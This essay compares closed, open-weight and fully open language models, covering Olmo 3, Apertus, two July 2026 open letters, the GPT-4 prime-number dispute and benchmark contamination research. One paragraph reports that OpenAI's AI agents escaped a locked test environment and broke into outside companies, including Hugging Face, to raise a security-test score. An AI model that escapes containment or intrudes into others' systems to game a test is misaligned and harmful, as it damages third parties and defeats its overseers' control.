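# Open Training Data, Open Models and the Charge That AI Safety Standards Are for Show

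## What a lab can publish about a model, and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from the ones before it. The companies and research institutes that build these models, "labs" for short, differ a great deal in how much they let outsiders see. Some sell access to a finished model and publish a report of its test results. Others let anyone download the model itself, and a few of these also release the text it learned from.

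A model has half a dozen separable parts, and a lab can publish some and keep the rest, so openness involves several decisions. People have long argued about which parts a lab should publish. Advocates of publication say that outsiders who had the model and its training text could find out what it can do, and they often add that the safety policies labs publish instead are public relations. Opponents reply that anyone who downloads a capable model can also use it to cause harm.

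### The parts of a model

The central part of what a lab can publish about a model is the weights, the billions of numbers that the model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and modify it by training it further, but they don't have a record of how the lab arrived at those numbers.

That record begins with the training data, which is all the text and other material the model learns from. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence of training data for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. Ai2 first pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages, scientific papers, code and mathematics. It then trained them on another 100 billion tokens with a higher share of mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents.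 The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has had little practice as an assistant.

Ai2 post-trained the base model in three stages. It first used worked examples of good answers, many with long step-by-step reasoning, and then pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same question. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever produced the good attempts. The post-training datasets are far smaller than the pretraining corpus, but they have a large effect on how the finished model behaves.

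The two overlap. Ai2 deliberately put instructions and reasoning traces into the 100-billion-token stage, before post-training officially began. A lab that published only its post-training data would therefore leave out some of the material that shaped the model's behaviour, and readers could not tell how much.

The last three things a lab can publish are the code that prepares the data and runs the training, checkpoints, and test results. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training, and they let researchers see when an ability appeared. Labs usually publish test results in a system card, a document released with the model that also describes its safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks). Readers have to take the results on trust unless the lab also gives outsiders the means to rerun the tests.

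### Closed, open-weight and fully open

Outsiders can use closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, only through their developers' services. The developer can watch what users type, block some of it, and change or withdraw the model overnight. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, an essay critical of the whole industry, objects that this control also lets a company hide a model's flaws from the public.

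An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the lab publishes the training data. Usually the lab does not publish the data, as is currently the case with Alibaba's Qwen series and Google's Gemma series. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Instella*, a paper from the chipmaker AMD about its own small model, that without the data, outside researchers cannot reproduce a model or work out how the choice of data affected it. It is also hard for them to check for contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. Labs may also withhold some of the weights. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Alibaba released no base model for Qwen 3 32B, so outsiders have only the post-trained version.

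A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and code, and usually its checkpoints. Examples include Olmo 3 and Apertus, a Swiss family of models.

| Part | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | usually | usually | yes, with code to rerun them |
| Final weights | no | yes | yes |
| Earlier checkpoints | no | seldom | usually |
| Training code | no | seldom complete | yes |
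| Pretraining data | no | seldom | yes |
| Post-training data | no | seldom | yes |

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. It published the token mixes it trained on, the larger pools it drew them from (9 trillion tokens for pretraining alone), and smaller samples for researchers with less computing power. It also published a dataset for each stage of post-training, the training logs, the intermediate checkpoints, and the code for preparing data, training, testing, and removing test questions from the training text.

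Apertus 1.5 comes from ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, and follows a first version from September 2025. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the release of two models, of 8 and 70 billion weights, with checkpoints from each stage of post-training, the training and testing code, and the example answers and preference pairs used in post-training. The team counts "open values" as part of full openness, so it also publishes the charter of principles that guided the models' behaviour. Downloaders must first agree to an acceptable-use policy, which gives the team a record of who agreed and a way to send them updates.

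The two releases handle pretraining data a little differently. Ai2 published the tokens themselves. For Apertus, the central document is a public list of datasets that anyone can download, with their versions and licences. Some of the image datasets consist of web addresses, and the team mentions dead links among the problems it had collecting the images. Someone who repeats the collection in two years may well get a slightly different set of images. This hardly matters for most research, but it shows that "fully open" releases can still differ in how they share their data.

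At Olmo's size, this much disclosure does not make a model much worse. Ettinger and colleagues compare a later version, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, with open-weight models of similar size on sixteen tests. It scores higher than Qwen 3 32B on seven and lower on nine. It does better on the 2025 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition (78.1 against 70.9), and far better on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions (68.1 against 37.3). It does worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (57.5 against 67.3), and on the coding test LiveCodeBench (83.3 against 90.2). It beats Gemma 3 27B on all sixteen, though Gemma does not reason at length before answering. Ai2, Olmo's developer, made these measurements itself. The November version was somewhat weaker, and Ai2 claimed only that it narrowed the gap to Qwen while training on about a sixth as many tokens. The software developer Simon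 Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, thought Ai2's claim to the best fully open model of its size held up, but added that it had little competition.

The main 32-billion-weight run took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips. Ai2 puts the cost at \$2.75 million, excluding research that might have lengthened the schedule. So a non-profit can build a respectable fully open model of moderate size, though this doesn't show that it could build a much larger one. Xu and colleagues say that fully open models are getting rarer as costs rise and still trail comparable open-weight models.

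"Open source" blurs these categories because many people apply it to any model they can download, while the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires the complete training code and detailed information about the data. The terms "open-weight" and "fully open" avoid this confusion. Critics call it open-washing when a company claims credit for openness but withholds what others would need to scrutinize the model.

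### Three claims that can all be true

The dispute mixes up three claims:

- Publishing a model's training data and weights improves outsiders' understanding of its capabilities.
- A lab's published safety standards can be public relations.
- Releasing a model's weights makes misuse easier.

"Capability" here means what a model can do when someone prompts it well or adapts it, which may be much more than it does by default. The published standards are mostly safety frameworks, in which a lab says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

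These claims don't contradict each other, and proving one doesn't settle the others. If a critic shows that a lab ignores its own safety framework, that is a good reason to distrust the lab, but no reason to think that strangers can safely hold its weights. If a lab shows that releasing its model would help people break into hospital computers, it has a case for keeping the weights, but it hasn't shown that its framework constrains it or given a reason to hide the list of websites it trained on. In much of the public dispute, one side proves its own claim and treats the other side's as refuted.

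The claim about understanding also depends on which part a lab publishes and what the person asking wants to know. *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*, an Interconnects essay by Nathan Lambert, who works on Olmo at Ai2, treats openness as a spectrum and describes what different groups want from it. People who fear a sudden jump in capability want to know about models that labs have built but not yet released. Those who study pretraining want base models. Some want a version without the filters and some of the refusal training, to see what harmful material it would produce, and others want the documents in which a lab states how it wants its model to behave. Downloadable weights serve some of these people well but are no use to those worried about unreleased models.

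Lambert argues for complete openness in his own work, but he accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic will not upload the weights of their best models. Given that, he writes, most of the harm he has seen from transparency is commercial. For some material, such as weights from before the safety training, he favours access for screened outsiders rather than publication.

### The two letters of July 2026

Two open letters, published four days apart, show where the argument stands. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the text of one as it first appeared on 24 July, signed by 25 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face (the main site for sharing models), Mozilla and Palantir. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Truthout. The later list on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes OpenAI,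 Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

A possible American ban prompted the letter. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X to argue against a ban, while the availability of Chinese models was in question. The letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, and invest in shared datasets and testing tools. It also defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

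On safety, it argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas many people can examine an open-weight model and repair its weaknesses. It concedes the main point against release, which is that developers cannot control weights once they are out, and modified versions are hard to trace. It does not ask any company to publish its own training data or the weights of any particular model, so OpenAI and Google could sign it without making ChatGPT or Gemini any more open.

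Individual employees of the leading labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,300 by early August. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. The signatories write that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

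The letter asks for a means of slowing down, but does not ask anyone to use it yet. The Decoder notes this and adds that the signatories disagree among themselves. The letter does not mention publishing weights or data, but it bears on the charge that safety standards are public relations, perhaps more than the signatories intended. They say that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If so, a company whose safety framework promises to hold back when it finds danger is promising to resist that pressure, and readers have some reason to ask what would make it keep the promise.

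An incident a week earlier gave material to both letters. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a security test. The agents were running in the developer's own tests, so the episode supports the claim that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe. It is also the sort of control failure that *Pacing the Frontier* warns about. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

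A reader can accept much of both letters, and several companies evidently do. OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the first, and senior people from all three signed the second. Truthout, which criticises both letters for taking private ownership of the technology for granted, says they are compatible because one addresses the spread of customisable models through the economy and the other addresses the few most advanced systems. That explanation seems right as long as open-weight models stay behind the best closed ones. If they caught up, the letters would conflict. A slowdown that governments imposed through a handful of labs would do little once comparable weights were on thousands of private machines, and a rule to prevent that would be the kind of restriction the *Open Weights* signatories oppose.

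## What it takes to understand a model's capabilities

Asking what a model can do raises several questions, and answering them requires different kinds of access. Suppose a clinic is thinking of using a language model to sort patients' letters by urgency.

If the staff want to know what the model does with a given set of letters, they can submit the letters and read the answers. An ordinary account with a closed model is enough. But the result will only be useful next month if the model hasn't changed.

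If a model marks a letter about chest pain as routine, the explanation may lie partly in its internal calculations, which only someone with the weights can examine, and partly in the training data, where such letters may have been rare or wrongly labelled.

They may also ask about the model's capability, meaning what it could do with better instructions or some further training. To find out, testers have to try many prompts and then train the model on worked examples. Anyone with the weights can do both. With a closed model, outsiders can do the training only if the developer sells it as a service, and OpenAI is closing its self-serve training service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations new to the service lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

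Finally, the clinic needs to know how well the model will sort the clinic's letters, which it can't learn from the weights or the training data. To find out, it needs a few hundred real letters, staff who have agreed which ones are urgent, and access to the exact system it would use. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, similarly tell researchers to check a model on their own task even if it scores well on standard tests. They recommend starting with small, open models, mainly because other people can then repeat the work, but a clinic that has already chosen a commercial service has to test that service.

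### Three problems with closed models

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful account of what kinds of access to a model support which conclusions. It is an argument about research methods and reports no new experiment. It identifies three problems with drawing general conclusions from tests of closed models.

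One difficulty is called the versioning problem. Other people can learn from a test of a model only if they get the same model when they ask for it by name. OpenAI changes ChatGPT regularly and has not always announced the changes. Some products also adapt to a user's earlier conversations, so two people may get different behaviour on the same day. Small changes can matter, because a model's performance can shift abruptly even when its developer only adds more training text from similar sources. Once the developer retires a model, nobody can repeat the research on it.

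A developer could fix much of this by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable time, and giving some assurance that they stay the same. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that does all of this. OpenAI offers dated versions of its models and promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available one. But it plans to retire the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after that version's date. Downloaded weights mostly avoid the problem because the file doesn't change. Researchers still have to record their hardware and software, which can also affect the output.

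The credit assignment problem arises because a chatbot is more than a language model. The developer may add hidden instructions (the system prompt), filters, web search, a calculator or a second model. If the chatbot does well at arithmetic, the calculator may be the reason. An outsider who sees only the final text can't tell which part produced the result.

The settings, instructions and software around a model can greatly affect how well it works. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, explains why users of the company's programming tool had been complaining for weeks. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep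 answers short, and later measured a 3% drop on one of its tests as a result. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API had none of these problems.

Anthropic had full access and still needed more than a week to find the cause of the bug, partly because its own tests did not reproduce the reported problems at first. Publishing the weights would have helped outsiders rule out the model itself as the cause, since they could have run it separately and found nothing wrong. It would not have shown them the bug, which was in the service built around the model, and that service is what most people use.

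The remaining problem Michaelov and colleagues raise is information restriction. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Users of a closed model normally see only the output text, but many useful tests need the probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something. "Leaves" is an unlikely word here but makes physical sense, while "water" doesn't make physical sense. A researcher can learn something about the model's grasp of the physical world by checking which word it gives a higher probability, even if neither is its first choice.

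Asking a model to state its probabilities doesn't replace reading them directly. If a doctor asks for three possible diagnoses and the probability of each, the model will produce numbers, but they may not match the probabilities it calculated. Rewording a test can also change what it measures. Researchers can test grammar by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to a correct sentence and a slightly altered, incorrect one. If they instead ask the model which sentence is correct, they are partly testing how well it answers questions, which favours larger and more heavily post-trained models.

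Michaelov and colleagues then set out which research goals each kind of model can support:

| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some model can do a task at least once | yes | yes |
| Produce candidate solutions that people can check, such as proofs | yes | yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | only if the version is stable | yes |
| Compare models | only if researchers also solve credit assignment | yes |
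| Explain behaviour from outputs | only if researchers solve all three problems | yes |
| Explain behaviour from the model's internals | no | sometimes; may need data or training code |

The right-hand column slightly overstates what open weights make possible. According to the checklist at the end of the same paper, a claim about a model's general ability may also require its training data. This is because the model may have memorised the test answers (contamination), in which case a fixed copy of the weights will give the same misleading score every time. Experiments with open training data have measured how large this effect can be.

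A model's weights are enough to establish what it answers, how confident it is, and how it compares with another model on the same questions. Researchers also need the training data to treat a high score as evidence of a general ability, or to say which part of the training produced a behaviour. They need checkpoints as well to find out when the behaviour appeared. Several training runs that differ only in their random starting point would also help, because some of a model's behaviour is due to chance.

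An outsider can show that a closed model can do something dangerous through a chat window alone, because one success is enough. Showing that it can't is far harder, because a failure may come from a poor prompt, a filter or a trained refusal, all of which someone with the weights could work around. People therefore need the weights more to check a lab's assurance that its model lacks a dangerous ability than to prove that it has one. Even with the weights, they can only report that they tried hard to elicit the ability and failed.

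Michaelov and colleagues respond to the objection that the best models are closed, so researchers who avoid them will study second-rate systems. They reply that nobody should accept a closed model's reported lead without evidence that the three problems have been dealt with. This seems right as a rule for scientific papers, but it is too strict as advice on choosing a tool, since the clinic can try two services on the same letters this week and pick the better one. Michaelov and colleagues also accept that people who study how a chatbot affects its users should study the chatbots that people actually use.

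### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A dispute from the summer of 2023 shows how easily people mistake a change in behaviour for a loss of capability. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They asked each version 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 a prime number?" and told it to reason step by step.

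GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 821 characters to about four, and in the paper's example, the June version answered only "No". Chen and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 had stopped following the instruction to reason. They also found that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%.

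Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test questions were prime, so they added 500 that were not. Each added number was the product of two primes, neither below 30, so that the models couldn't use shortcuts such as looking at the last digit.

None of the four versions, March and June of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, was good at identifying primes. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version almost none. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. On a test made up only of primes, a model that always says "prime" gets 100% and one that never does gets 0%. If half the numbers are prime, both get 50%, the same as random guessing.

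The long answers from March had made GPT-4 look competent. In one, it correctly listed the possible divisors of 19997 and then declared, without doing any of the divisions, that none of them divided it. The drop in programming was also less serious than it looked. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running when the test submitted the whole answer. Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code inside the marks was correct.

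This reply shows that the study had no evidence of lost capability. It doesn't show that GPT-4 kept all its abilities, which would have required a much wider set of tests. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued more generally that a model gets its capabilities from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat often, and that the cheaper training that follows mostly changes which of them it displays. This view was reasonable in 2023 but is less reliable now that labs do so much training after pretraining, because reinforcement learning of the kind Ai2 used for Olmo 3 may add abilities as well as bring out existing ones.

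A change in behaviour can still seriously disrupt users' work. If a company's software passes GPT-4's code straight to another program, a few extra formatting marks will break the software. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and say that users who have to find new prompts will take little comfort in knowing the model still has the ability.

Nobody outside OpenAI could determine why the answers had flipped. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Kapoor suggests that the later training may have included fewer primes and more composite numbers. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia, suggests that new safety limits may have accidentally made the model less verbose about primes. OpenAI declined to comment on the study.

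Researchers with the weights of both versions could have measured how far the balance between "yes" and "no" had moved and looked for the change inside the model. They would also have needed OpenAI's post-training data to test Kapoor's suggestion.

But Narayanan and Kapoor needed neither to find the flaw, because Chen and colleagues had published their questions and the models' answers, and OpenAI still offered both versions. OpenAI later shut down the March version on 26 March 2026 and set 23 October 2026 as the last day for the June version. After that, outsiders can still read the old answers, but they can't put new questions to either version through the standard API.

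In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor listed three hard problems in testing language models: sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, whether the test measures what it claims to measure, and contamination, where test questions appear in the training data. Open training data helps most with contamination. A test of whether a model can identify prime numbers that used only primes would have been just as misleading with a fully open model.

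### The case for publication, premise by premise

The argument that publishing weights and training data improves the public's understanding of AI has three premises:

1. Developers' claims about their models need independent checking.
2. Published weights and training data let outsiders do the checking.
3. What the outsiders find reaches the people who use the models.

Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) makes the clearest recent case that researchers need the data, code, checkpoints and test results behind a model to reproduce its results and assess claims about its safety. Ai2 published it on 24 July, the same day as the *Open Weights* letter, and asks for much more than the letter does. Ai2 argues that trust comes from "allowing independent researchers to examine the evidence" instead of relying on the developer's word.

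There is good evidence that claims about models' capabilities need checking. Stoltz and colleagues describe an attempt to confirm seven papers which reported that reinforcement learning had improved models' reasoning. The checkers could not find the improvements, because the papers had understated how well the models did before the training. Another review examined 76 papers claiming that machine learning solved a class of equations faster than older methods, and found that 60 had made the older methods look worse than they were. A company with a product to sell has at least as much reason as a researcher to choose a flattering comparison.

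Ai2 gives examples to support the premise that openness makes checking possible. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used Olmo's weights and training data to study demographic bias in medical uses, and to check whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on. A group that included the MD Anderson Cancer Center searched the training text to investigate how models reason about drug names. A third group used the data and checkpoints to study contamination. Ai2 says that a fully open model was essential in every case. Ai2 has an interest in saying so because it builds these models, but it is hard to see how anyone could have done the training-data parts of this work on ChatGPT.

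All of these studies are about Olmo, but most people use other models. A finding about Olmo's training data applies to ChatGPT only if the two are alike in the relevant way, and outsiders can't easily check that because OpenAI keeps its data private. Researchers can use an open model to show that a problem is possible and how it comes about, but not how serious the same problem is in a closed model. This is a reason to want the leading labs to publish their own data, and not to expect too much from publication by Ai2 alone.

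The premise about users is the weakest. Ai2 mostly discusses researchers and institutions, and says little about how their findings would reach anyone else. Hardly any users will look at the training data themselves. One person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 30,000 years to read the text Ai2 used to pretrain Olmo 3. Any benefit to ordinary users has to come through researchers who analyse the data, journalists who report the researchers' findings, and people who build tools such as OLMoTrace, which looks up training passages that match a model's answer.

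Most of the evidence on whether shorter documents change what people do concerns developers. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers use these pages to describe a model's training, uses and limits. Of the cards, 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation, the subjects a cautious user would most want to know about.

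The team also ran an experiment in which one member wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team then compared how weekly downloads changed over the next three weeks for these models and for 92 similar models that got no new card. Downloads rose moderately for the models with new cards, which suggests that documentation affects which models people try. But most people who download models from Hugging Face are developers, and downloads don't show whether they understood a model better or just thought a well-documented one looked more professional.

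One person interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) wondered how many people would read a whole model card in advance when they were busy at work. Another thought the standard card was excellent for an engineer but was not sure it gave the engineer's client what they needed.

After Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in its programming tool, it put notices in the product telling users they could raise it again. Most left it where it was, although enough users complained that Anthropic eventually restored the higher setting. Perhaps many were content with faster answers, but the notices were in plain view, concerned a tool people used for their work, and took one command to act on. A report on the contents of a training corpus would be much harder for users to notice and act on.

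A brief search found no study of whether documentation changes what ordinary users believe about a chatbot or which one they choose. Researchers could fill this important gap fairly cheaply. They could show some users a short, accurate account of a model's weaknesses and others the developer's usual description, then ask both groups to predict which tasks the model would get wrong.

Until someone does this, the prime-number dispute is one of the few cases where outside research on a model's abilities has reached a wide public. It spread quickly through headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, and most people who read them probably never saw the correction. Other experts could find the mistake because the evidence was open, but the mistake still spread. How much publication helps ordinary users probably depends on how carefully others interpret the evidence for them.

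## What open training data shows about benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. People use a model's score to predict how well it will answer new questions of the same kind. Contamination, which occurs when benchmark questions appear in the training data, makes that prediction unreliable because the model may have memorised the answers.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right. Model B would get only half right on questions it hadn't seen, but its training data contained 40 of the test questions. It gets 36 of those right and 30 of the other 60, so it scores 66 and beats A. Anyone with B's training data could look for the leaked questions and drop them. On the remaining 60, A gets about 36 right and B gets 30, so A, the better model, is ahead.

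This repair works only if the search finds all 40 leaked questions and if training on them didn't help B answer the others. A search of Olmo 3's training data gives reasons to doubt both conditions.

### The same problem in other words

An exact duplicate is training text that contains a test question word for word, apart from formatting. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, also looked for semantic duplicates. These training items look different from the test question, but learning to solve them teaches a model enough to solve the test question too.

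Their example comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks for beginners. The task is to flatten a nested list, so that [1, [2, [3, 4]]] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4]. The benchmark's solution keeps a pile of unfinished lists and works through it in a loop. Olmo 3's training data contains a function that does the same job by calling itself whenever it reaches an inner list. The two programs have different structures and mostly different variable names.

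Most developers' filters miss such pairs because they look for matching strings of text, often 13 words in a row. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper from the developers of an open-source model family, describes a typical filter. They searched all their training data for runs of eight words that also occur in a benchmark question, scored the overlaps and removed the matching documents. Even in the worst dataset, only 0.026% of documents matched. But the paper says the search will not find paraphrased or translated questions, so the low figure covers only nearly word-for-word copies.

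### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues could look for the rest because Ai2 had published what Olmo 3 trained on. They took about 260 gigabytes of it, made up of all the post-training data for one version of the model and a random 1% of the pretraining text, excluding long documents. A separate model turned each passage into a list of numbers (an embedding), so passages with similar meanings got similar lists. The team could then rank the passages by how close they were in meaning to each benchmark question.

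Two programming problems can share a topic but need different solutions, so a close passage isn't always a duplicate. For MBPP and CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, the team used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check 100 close passages per problem from each of five training datasets for duplicates. The larger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs Flash had flagged.

By this method, every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate in the data, and so did 76% of the CodeForces problems.

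The team tested the judge on 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It correctly identified at least 96% of the pairs in which both texts posed the same task. It did worse when the test problem was a special case of the training problem, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

False positives may have inflated Spiesberger and colleagues' figures, although they conclude that the figures are lower bounds. A problem counts as contaminated if it has even one duplicate, and a judge that wrongly flags 5% of passages will almost certainly flag at least one passage in a set of 100, even if none is a duplicate. The recheck should have removed many of these mistakes. A better reason to trust the MBPP result is that about 40% of the close passages turned out to be duplicates, far more than such errors could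 produce. Also, the team found a duplicate for 90% of the problems when it checked only the closest match.

Still, the 100% figure sounds worse than it is. In 43% of the MBPP pairs and 63% of the CodeForces pairs, the two texts pose different problems that the same algorithm solves. Another MBPP task asks for the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a one-line C function. Any large collection of code will contain exercises like this, and learning the formula from them isn't cheating. Calling this contamination a problem requires evidence that it distorts scores.

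The usual filters catch few semantic duplicates. The team ran the filters that developers had described for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, along with some standard alternatives, on the pairs it had found. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.27% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.57%. These figures somewhat understate how well the filters work, because Ai2 had already filtered this data and removed some of the easy cases.

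The team also found a clear mistake in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, which contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test puzzles word for word. ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver works out, say, who lives in which house from a list of clues. Ai2 had reported that the model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% before reinforcement learning to 32.9% after it. Spiesberger and colleagues think the rise probably came from training on the test puzzles. Ai2 has since fixed the error.

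The model failed two-thirds of the test even though it had trained on about half the puzzles, so contamination does not guarantee a high score.

### How much duplicates raise a score

To measure the effect of duplicates, the team split each of three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3's 7-billion-weight model on copies of one half, with worked reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves. For the third benchmark, MuSR, they used 250 short murder mysteries with two suspects each. A program builds each mystery from a tree of facts, so the team could make a semantic duplicate by keeping the logic and generating a new story around it.

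The paper also pairs each benchmark with a control, a different test of a related ability. If the model has improved at reasoning in general, its control score should rise too. If it has improved only at the benchmark, its control score should stay flat, a pattern the paper calls shallow generalization.

| Benchmark | Before training | After exact copies (seen / unseen half) | After semantic duplicates (seen / unseen half) | Control, before and after semantic duplicates |
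|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 87.5% / 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

The MuSR row uses the most heavily altered duplicates, while the ZebraLogic row uses simple paraphrases. Training on either exact or rewritten copies of some MuSR mysteries raised the model's score on the unseen ones by about 20 points. Training on passages that were only close in meaning had almost no effect, so the gain depended on the duplicates. On ZebraLogic, training on paraphrases made no real difference, and training on a version that also changed the categories and shuffled the clues lowered the score by more than 8 points. The 7-point rise on unseen MBPP problems could easily be chance, given the paper's margins of error.

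The controls are the weakest part of the study. Olmo 3 got 28% on TrueDetective, the set of detective stories used as the control for MuSR, where guessing gets about 24%. A model that close to chance might improve at reading mysteries without scoring higher. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which hardly test the same ability. The only good match was HumanEval, a programming benchmark used as the control for MBPP, and the score on it rose by almost 12 points. So the experiments give good evidence that duplicates of some questions can raise the score on others, but much less evidence that the improvement is limited to the benchmark.

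Another experiment used fewer duplicates. The team estimated from MBPP that about 4 in every 10,000 training passages duplicate any given test problem. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four per mystery. After ten passes through this data, Olmo 3 scored 62.4% on the other 125 mysteries, against 51.0% for a version trained without duplicates. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B scored 68.9% against 59.0%, and Qwen3.5 9B scored 74.7% against 63.3%.

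Spiesberger and colleagues call this the natural rate of contamination, but it is high for MuSR. They took it from beginners' programming tasks, which are common on the web, whereas their search found no MuSR mysteries in the Olmo data. The Olmo result is also fragile, though the Qwen results are steadier. The two Olmo versions were level after five passes, and about half of the final gap appeared because the uncontaminated version got worse.

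If the effect is real, removing the leaked questions may not fix the comparison in the invented example. Suppose training on the 40 leaked questions had taught model B the style of the test, so that it got 39 of the other 60 right instead of 30. B would then still beat A's 36 on those 60. Only a different test of the same ability could show that B was the weaker model.

### The Qwen gains

Researchers could search Olmo 3's training data for leaked benchmark questions. Alibaba released the weights of its Qwen2.5 models but not the training data, and researchers spent much of 2025 arguing over results that the data might have explained.

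The dispute concerned reinforcement learning on maths problems. In this training, a program gives each of the model's attempts a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct rewards with useless ones. It measured the result on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems, on which Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% before the training.

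Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and rewarding attempts at random raised it by 21.4. The wrong-answer and random rewards did little for Llama and Olmo 2 models, and made some of them worse. This was a problem because many researchers had tested new training methods mainly on Qwen. Shao and colleagues tried two of those methods on other model families and found that the gains often disappeared.

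A random reward carries no information about the answer, so something in the training method must have turned it into a signal. Shao and colleagues point to a rule in the algorithm that limits how far an update can shift each token's probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with a limit of 20% either way. If a token starts with a probability of 0.85, the rule pushes it back up when it falls below 0.68, but would push it down only above 1.02, which no probability can reach. So on average, random rewards make likely tokens even more likely. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, both of which it can reach, so it gets no such one-sided push.

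This explains how random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. The two studies disagree about what that was.

Shao and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from extra training with useless rewards to its habit of reasoning in Python. Before that training, 65% of the model's answers contained Python code, though it couldn't run the code, and these answers were right more often than the others. Training with useless rewards raised the share above 90%. The team got part of the gain without training by making every answer begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python, which raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4%.

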